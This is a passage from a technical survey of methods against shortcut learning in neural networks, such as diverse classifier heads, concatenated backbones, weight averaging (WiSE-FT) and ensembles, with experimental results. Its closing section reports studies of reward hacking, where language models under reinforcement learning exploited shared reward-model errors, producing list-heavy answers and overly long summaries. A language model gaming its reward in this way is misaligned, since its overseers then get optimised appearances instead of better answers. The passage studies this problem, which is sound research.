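The same pattern appeared on the stacked digits and photographs. D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5, and accuracy dropped by up to 30 points away from these values. Changing the penalty strength or the number of classifiers did not make up for the drop. As r approached 1, both methods fell to chance, because the two features cannot be told apart when they are completely correlated in both the training data and the unlabelled data.

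DivDis succeeded on Waterbirds partly because its unlabelled images came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. This is the best case for DivDis. Images from a real new setting would rarely be so well balanced, and calculating r requires labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* raises a related objection that such methods need data from a particular test setting, which may not be known in advance.

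### Diverse classifiers can all be wrong

Even with suitable unlabelled data, searching for classifiers that disagree may not find the right one. Benoit and colleagues proved that for n test images and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data and are no more accurate than random guessing, even though any two of them agree on at most half of the test images.

Four test images are enough to show how. Suppose the correct answer is class A for all of them, which can be written AAAA. Consider seven classifiers with these answers:

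AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA, BAAB, BBBB

Any two of these classifiers agree on either two images or none, so they disagree as much as DivDis or D-BAT could require. But none of them gets more than two images right. A flexible network can fit the training labels and give any of these answers on the test images, so neither fitting the labels nor requiring disagreement rules these classifiers out.

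The proposition proves only that such collections exist, not that training finds them. Benoit and colleagues found that the second classifiers from DivDis and D-BAT also reflected the network's bias toward some features over others. Searching for diverse classifiers therefore still depends on architecture and pretraining to make the core feature one of the easier alternatives.

### The choice of backbone

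Benoit and colleagues tested this dependence by running both methods on ResNet-50s and vision transformers with different kinds of pretraining. One task was completely correlated Waterbirds. The other was Office-Home, in which networks learned 65 kinds of object from product pictures and clip art and were then tested on real-world photographs. They scored the best classifier each search found, as if selection always succeeded.

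The best backbone beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points, and no backbone was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of these results. The vision transformer with the highest ImageNet accuracy, pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images (MAE), did much worse than the best backbone in every test. Another transformer, pretrained with DINO, ranked third on ImageNet but failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

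Adding classifiers did not close these gaps. On Waterbirds, D-BAT with its second-best backbone, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, scored 57.1% on the worst group whether it used two, three, four or five classifiers. DivDis with its second-best backbone, pretrained with MoCo-v2, stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, more than 30 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues had reported for it on the same task. With as many as 64 heads, DivDis became less accurate. But extra heads can help when the data contain more than two predictive features. On the four-part collages, Lee and colleagues got 75.1% on house numbers with four heads and 66.5% with two.

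The best backbone also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five and kept only training images on which two shortcuts also gave the right label. A fully connected network tended to learn one shortcut, and a ResNet-18 tended to learn the other. When the fully connected network's shortcut gave the wrong label on every unlabelled image used by D-BAT, that network scored 89.2% and the ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. When the ResNet-18's shortcut was the one that was always wrong, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

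These experiments used backbones from before 2023, but newer ones also differ widely. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained heads on frozen backbones with a single synthetic image per class. On Spawrious, a dataset with misleading backgrounds, accuracy was 80.8% with DINOv2 but 43.1% with CLIP. The gap may be larger than in ordinary use because the heads had so little training data.

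### Combining directions instead of choosing a classifier

A selection stage that can pick only one classifier fails if the core feature is split between several of them. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, avoid this by combining the candidates. Their method works on a frozen pretrained backbone, in two steps:

1. On the training data, find the direction in feature space that best predicts the label. Then find the best one at right angles to it, and continue until there are d directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.
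2. Describe each image by its position along these d directions, and fit a small head to a few labelled examples from the new setting.

The two-feature example shows why combining can be necessary. With a core feature of size 1 and a shortcut of size 2, every training example is y·(1, 2). The first direction is (1, 2), which mixes both features. The second is (2, −1), which gives every training example a score of zero and so predicts nothing on its own. But

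(1, 2) + 2·(2, −1) = (5, 0)

uses only the core feature. A few labelled minority examples are enough to find this combination, whereas choosing one of the two directions would not recover it.

Fewer directions mean fewer weights to fit, but the directions may miss what the new setting requires. Chen and colleagues proved that the additional error on the new setting is at most proportional to

‖(I − Π_d) w*‖ + (√d + B √log(1/δ)) / √M

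with probability at least 1 − δ. Here w* is the best linear classifier for the new setting, (I − Π_d)w* is the part of it outside the d directions, M is the number of labelled examples and B is an upper limit on the loss. The first term shrinks as d grows and the second increases. In the experiments, one direction was best when the shortcut still worked in the new setting. More were better when the test data were minority examples from Waterbirds or CelebA.

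The table compares the method with DFR, Chen and colleagues' name for fitting a head to all the features of the same frozen backbone. Both methods used the same labels from the new setting.

| Head | Living-17, 1 label per class | Living-17, 5 labels per class | Satellite images, 1 label per class | Satellite images, 5 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 87.1% | 98.8% | 17.5% | 35.1% |
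| Random directions | 85.7% | 99.2% | 16.3% | 33.3% |
| Project and Probe | 91.2% | 99.2% | 20.2% | 37.2% |

Project and Probe's advantage over a head trained on all the features was largest with few labels and mostly disappeared on Living-17 with five labels per class. Random directions did not give the same advantage, so using fewer features was not enough to produce it. But Project and Probe learned its directions from the large labelled training set, while the head on all the features used only the labels from the new setting, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the additional labels from the benefit of diversity.

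### What each approach needs

A text description can replace some of this data when the backbone connects images and text. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image features into 50 concepts, uses text descriptions to identify the background concepts, and removes them before zero-shot classification. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. However, the method requires someone to know that the background is the shortcut.

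The table shows the information each method needs besides the ordinary training set, not counting data for tuning its settings.

| Method | Balanced data with group labels | Unlabelled data from the new setting | A few labels from the new setting | Text description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | yes | no | no | no |
| DivDis and D-BAT | no | yes, or from a related setting | yes, to choose a classifier | no |
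| Aligned-gradient penalty | no | no | yes, to choose a classifier | no |
| Project and Probe | no | no | yes, to fit a small head | no |
| Removing CLIP concepts | no | no | no | yes |

For DivDis and the gradient penalty, a person can replace the labels by inspecting what each classifier uses. Diversification reduces the number of labels needed, often to a handful, but every row still has at least one "yes" because some outside information is necessary under complete correlation.

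### Diverse heads compared with last-layer retraining

The closest test from 2025 or 2026 appears to be by To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*. They train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 or BERT in the ordinary way on the downstream data, freeze it, and replace its head with 15 classifiers fitted to held-out data.

Each classifier has one point in feature space per class, called a prototype, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's features. Two measures keep the classifiers different. Each trains on a different random subset of the held-out data, and a penalty discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions:

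Σ |⟨pᵢ, pⱼ⟩| / (n·d)

The sum runs over pairs of prototypes of the same class, n is the number of classifiers so far, and d is the number of features. The final prediction averages the probabilities from all 15 classifiers, so there is no selection stage.

The table compares this method with DFR on worst-group accuracy. In the comparison without group labels, both methods used the same backbone. In the comparison with group labels, the DFR figures are the ones Kirichenko and colleagues published, and the prototypes used a backbone trained for longer and with stronger augmentation than in the first comparison.

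| Head | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, no group labels | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Prototypes, no group labels | 91.0% | 81.9% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| DFR, group labels | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Prototypes, group labels | 94.1% | 90.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

The prototypes helped most without group labels, where they led by 2 to 8 points. With group labels, they led by at most 2 points, and some of that lead could be due to the different backbones.

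Diversity explains only part of the gains. On four datasets, To and colleagues found that 15 prototypes per class improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7% over a single prototype, and that using more than 15 didn't help further. But an ensemble of linear heads trained on different balanced subsets did only about as well as DFR, so the advantage came partly from classifying by distance, not just from training several heads on different data.

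These experiments included minority examples in both the training and the held-out data, so they do not test the case where the shortcut and the label are completely correlated. Every backbone had also been trained on the downstream task, so the experiments do not show whether diverse heads would beat last-layer retraining on a frozen foundation model, such as DINOv3, when both receive the same few labels. Waterbirds may be a poor dataset for testing this. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer did not seem to pick up the dataset's background shortcut, and does not explain why.

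## Does combining several trained networks add features that one pretrained network lacks?

Joining separately pretrained networks can add features that a single network of the same total size lacks, because one training run tends to drop features that are redundant on its own data. Averaging a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version also improves accuracy on shifted data, but the reason appears to be that the two models rely on different shortcuts and make different mistakes. Neither method corrects a shortcut that all the combined models share.

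### Adding features and choosing classifiers

DivDis and D-BAT choose one of several classifiers, whereas joining representations keeps every network. Each image passes through several backbones, and a single head receives their concatenated features. The head can then combine features from different backbones.

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give a test for whether this adds anything. Let C(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that a linear head can reach with the features Φ. For any two sets of features,

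C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C(Φ₂)

because the head can always give the features in Φ₁ zero weight. If the loss on the left is strictly lower, Φ₁ contains something useful that a linear head could not get from Φ₂. The answer depends on the data, and two sets of features can be interchangeable on the training data but not on new data.

### Why one training run leaves features out

Suppose the feet and the bill each identify every waterbird in a training set. Once a network recognises the feet, learning the bill does not lower its training loss further, so training does not favour keeping a bill feature. Weight decay also tends to remove features that look redundant. The bill helps only on new pictures, such as those where water hides the feet.

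Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. Weight decay raised accuracy on those classes from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they froze each backbone and fitted a head for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the network trained with weight decay reached 29.2%, compared with 49.7% for the one trained without it.

In their main experiment, they trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the images. They then joined the networks' frozen features and fitted linear heads on them for other tasks. The table compares the results with those of single networks. iNaturalist 2018 is a large collection of photographs of plants and animals.

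| Backbone | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One wider ResNet-50 | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
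| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The four separately trained networks beat the single wide network of the same size by only half a point on ImageNet, but by nine points on iNaturalist. The number of features cannot explain the larger gain on iNaturalist, because four networks trained together gave the head just as many. In networks trained together, one branch accounted for nearly all of the performance, and the branches' ImageNet accuracies differed by as much as 73 points.

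A network may learn more features during training than it keeps at the end. Zhang and Bottou saved five copies of a network at regular intervals during one training run with a high learning rate, and joined their features. On tasks with one or five labelled images per class, the five copies together did about as well as five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single copy.

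The advantage of combining networks did not disappear with more pretraining data. Zhang and Bottou joined four networks of different sizes from SEER, a family pretrained without labels on a billion Instagram images. With frozen features, joined networks gave the best results overall on four recognition tasks. After fine-tuning, the four networks reached 85.5% on ImageNet with 2.3 billion parameters in total, while the largest single SEER network reached 85.8% with 10 billion.

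Fine-tuning all the weights of the joined network at once gave very poor results, which Zhang and Bottou attribute to the same loss of redundant features. They had more success fine-tuning each network separately, then freezing them all and training one head on the joined features.

These tasks measure transfer to new categories, so the added features need not be core features in the sense of Waterbirds. The closest test to one where a shortcut stops working used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Ordinary training reached 66.6% on a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Starting from five joined networks gave 75.0%, and starting from 20 gave 76.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Compressing the 20 into one network, by training it to reproduce their outputs, kept about two thirds of the gain (73.2%). Bonsai, an earlier method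 that reweights the training data to discourage features the network has already learned, reached 78.2% with two rounds of searching, so deliberate diversification found something that 20 random seeds had not.

### Feature Augmented Training

Bonsai trains whole networks repeatedly and then has to merge them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a way to accumulate features in one backbone, called Feature Augmented Training (FeAT). It has five steps:

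1. Attach a new, randomly initialised head to the backbone and train both on the training set.
2. Divide the training examples into those the model classifies correctly (the retention set) and those it gets wrong (the augmentation set).
3. Attach another new head and continue training the backbone. The new head has to do well on whichever augmentation set currently has the highest loss, while the earlier heads have to keep working on their retention sets.
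4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new round no longer finds a predictive feature or begins to destroy earlier ones.
5. Average the heads.

If φ is the backbone and wₖ the head of round k, training in that round minimises

max over augmentation sets A of L_A(wₖ, φ) + λ Σ L_R(wᵢ, φ)

The sum runs over the earlier rounds i, each with its own retention set R, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old features. The first augmentation set is the whole training set. Chen and colleagues kept only the latest sets and head in their experiments to save memory.

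FeAT is based on the idea that a network that has learned the shortcut misclassifies mainly minority examples, so the next round has to find a feature that works on them. If the shortcut correlates perfectly with the label, or the network has memorised its minority examples, the augmentation set of misclassified examples is empty and FeAT has no examples from which to learn a new feature.

Chen and colleagues first tested FeAT on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but mostly indicates the wrong label at test time. They froze the features and used invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to train a single classifier on them, with the aim of making it optimal in every training environment. Accuracy was 59.8% with features from ordinary training, 70.3% with Bonsai and 70.6% with FeAT. A network trained without the shortcut reached 72.0%. When the classifier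 was trained in the ordinary way instead of with IRM, FeAT's features gave only 17.3%, so richer features did not stop the classifier from using colour.

FeAT also has to stop after the right number of rounds. Accuracy on the shifted digits was 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two, and 10.1% after three. Accuracy on the retention sets also fell in the third round, from 88.1% to 43.8%, so a user with no shifted data could have seen the problem.

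On real datasets, Chen and colleagues refitted the heads with DFR and also trained further with group DRO and other methods. This comparison is needed to tell whether an improvement comes from better features or a better head. The table gives average accuracy for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Group DRO after ordinary training | Group DRO after FeAT | New head after ordinary training | New head after FeAT |
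|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 71.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| WILDS-FMoW | 33.0% | 33.6% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

FeAT improved all three group DRO results, but the gains nearly disappeared after the linear heads were refitted. The largest remaining gain, 1.5 points on satellite images, is within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, Chen and colleagues applied further ordinary training and obtained 68.1% starting from FeAT and 55.5% starting from ordinary training, yet the refitted heads scored the same. FeAT seems to have made the core feature there easier for training to use without adding to what a linear head could already extract. Refitting on Camelyon17 used some images from the test hospital, so the resulting 95% is not a fair estimate of accuracy at an unseen hospital.

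### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Ten joined networks need ten times the computation for every prediction. WiSE-FT, a method from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combines two models at no extra cost. It fine-tunes a model such as CLIP that can already classify images zero-shot, and then averages each weight before and after fine-tuning:

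θ = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned

The result is a single network of the original size. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. The table shows their results for a large CLIP transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column is the average over five shifted test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contains photos of everyday objects in varied scenes.

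| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Trained head, frozen backbone | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| The same, averaged with zero-shot | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| The same, averaged with zero-shot | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the shifted images, as studies of feature distortion would predict. Averaging more than reversed this drop and also slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet.

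The rows for the frozen backbone show that combining models can help without adding features. The zero-shot and trained models share a backbone, so averaging their weights produces another linear head on the same features. That head was 3.3 points better on shifted images than the trained one. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models often make different predictions. When they did, the combined model usually matched the zero-shot model on most of the shifted datasets, because the zero-shot model's scores there favored one class more strongly. On ImageNet, it usually matched the trained model.

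Averaging the weights of whole networks works only if the networks are closely related. For two networks trained from different random weights, the average is usually no better than random guessing. A fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained model's weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two. WiSE-FT therefore can't merge the separately pretrained networks that Zhang and Bottou joined.

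*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to an early and a late copy of a language model from one fine-tuning run. The late copy solved more mathematics problems on its first attempt, while the early one produced more varied attempts. The averaged model kept both advantages. Reinforcement learning reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either copy. More varied attempts are not evidence of additional features.

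### Averaging models with different shortcuts

A small calculation shows one way the average of two flawed models can be better than both. Suppose a positive score means a correct prediction, and each model's score is the sum of a core signal of 1 and a shortcut signal of 1.5. In the new setting, the shortcut reverses 30% of the time. A single model scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 when the shortcut holds and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when it reverses, so it errs 30% of the time.

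Now average two models that use different shortcuts, such as the background and the animal's fur, which reverse independently:

| Shortcuts reversed | Probability | Average score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 49% | 2.5 | correct |
| one | 42% | 1 | correct |
| both | 9% | −0.5 | wrong |

When one shortcut reverses, the two shortcut signals cancel and the core signal decides. The error rate falls from 30% to 9%. If both models use the same shortcut, the two signals always reverse together and the error rate stays at 30%. In general, with a reversal rate q and a correlation ρ between the reversals, the average errs at the rate

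q² + ρ q(1 − q)

which for q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5 is 19.5%. The average contains no better core feature than either model did. It also offers no protection in a group where both shortcuts are always reversed, so a large gain in average accuracy is compatible with no gain in worst-group accuracy.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that WiSE-FT works this way. They found that it correctly classifies many shifted images that both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model get wrong. Averaging two models' scores can correct such errors when there are more than two classes. Suppose a dog with brown fur stands on grass. A model that uses the background gives dog, cow and camel the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0), because cows usually stand on grass. A model that uses the fur gives (0.4, 0, 0.6), because camels are usually brown.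 Both models are wrong, but the average of their scores is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which correctly ranks dog first.

In one theoretical model, each shortcut takes a random value with probability p in the new setting. With three classes, it therefore points to a given wrong class with probability p/3. A classifier with two core features and three shortcuts chooses that class outright only if all three shortcuts point to it. When p = 0.9, the probability of this is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If two such classifiers have no features in common, their average has four core features and six shortcuts. At least five of the six shortcuts must then point to the same wrong class, which has a probability of 1.1%.

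The theory also suggests why averaging weights can beat averaging predictions. In a model that multiplies feature weights by head weights, a feature that both classifiers use counts twice when the predictions are averaged but four times when the weights are averaged, because both factors double. This helps if the shared features are mostly core features, but it can hurt if they are mostly shortcuts.

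Lin and colleagues tested the account on digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. When each patch kept its relation to the label with probability 0.3 at test time, two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their predictions gave 78.6%. At a probability of 0.1, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging gave 29.3%. With one patch instead of 32, both networks learned the same shortcut and averaging barely helped, as in the calculation above.

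The evidence that real CLIP models differ in this way is weaker, since it includes heat maps for example images. But the results supported the theory's prediction that if one model's scores are much larger than the other's, that model dominates the average and the benefit shrinks. Fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident. On ImageNet-A it was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it again with label smoothing and Mixup, two techniques that reduce overconfidence, before averaging. Accuracy on the five shifted test sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9% for a ViT-B/16. Dividing the original fine-tuned weights by a constant gave nearly the same result, so most of the improvement came from balancing the two models rather than from better fine-tuning.

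### Fine-tuning with very large dropout

If fine-tuning neglects features that the backbone already has, a method that forces it to use more of them should match or beat an ensemble. Zhang and Bottou (2024) tried this in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* by randomly setting 90% of the features entering the head to zero at every training step, so that the head cannot depend on any one feature.

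The experiments used four datasets that each contain several kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches. One kind was left out of training and used for testing, and the table gives the average accuracy on it. The combinations use copies of the network saved during one fine-tuning run.

| Fine-tuning method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| Averaging the weights of saved copies | 72.9% | 70.6% |
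| Averaging the predictions of saved copies | 72.9% | 70.5% |
| 90% dropout | 74.0% | 71.4% |

Averaging the predictions of copies trained with dropout raised the ResNet-50's score only slightly further, to 74.6%. A single network could therefore provide at least most of the ensembles' benefit, although all the differences are small.

The benefit of dropout depended on pretraining. Dropout rates above 50% lowered accuracy when training started from random weights. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with a simple recipe, 90% dropout raised accuracy from 70.0% to 70.6%. For one pretrained on the same images with much more varied augmentation, the same dropout rate raised accuracy from 72.0% to 74.0%. Better pretraining with ordinary fine-tuning therefore beat simpler pretraining with dropout. Zhang and Bottou conclude that fine-tuning uses features already in the network, sometimes in its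 inner layers, but does not create new ones. Their datasets have only 10,000 to 25,000 images, so this may not hold for a task such as MultiNLI, where training on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs greatly improved what a linear head could extract.

### Does the diversity have to come from pretraining?

*Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out that pretraining is too expensive for providers to release several copies of a model, so most users have only one to start from. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) found that models fine-tuned from the same weights end up in the same low-loss region, which limits their diversity. Ensembles improved when training explored more of that region, but models that left it lost the benefits of pretraining.

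In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) measured how much is lost by starting from one pretrained model. They built ensembles of up to 15 ResNet-50s for 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. A single fine-tuned network averaged 70.6%. Ensembles from one pretrained network reached 74.9% when only the random seed of fine-tuning varied and 75.6% when the fine-tuning settings varied too. Ensembles of networks pretrained with different seeds reached 76.5%. Ensembles from one pretrained network thus achieved most of the gain, and separate pretraining added about one point. On shifted versions of ImageNet, diversity from pretraining added 2.2 points more than diversity from fine-tuning.

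In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on reward models, which score a language model's answers. The language model can learn to exploit mistakes in these scores, which is called reward hacking. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models.

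All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary preference data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The answers that one model picked got higher scores from models with the same pretraining than from models with different pretraining, which suggests that models with the same pretraining shared some mistakes. The gap remained in the largest models tested, which had 3 billion parameters.

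Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with summaries from the original language model. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately. But on dialogue, a second evaluator found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, and on a task that rewarded factual accuracy they were about equally good.

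Even the separately pretrained ensembles shared errors, and reinforcement learning amplified them. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, though lists made up only about 8% of the preferred answers in the human data and a similar share of the rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied more from the original, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so averaging the scores could not expose the errors.

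A likely reason is that the five T5 models learned from the same text collection, and all 25 reward models for a task learned from the same labelled data. A new seed changes which features a network keeps but not which features predict the label. More varied pretraining data might make the errors less alike, but in Mustafa and colleagues' results, ensembles of networks pretrained on different subsets of a large image collection averaged 76.4%, practically the same as ensembles whose networks differed only in their pretraining seed.
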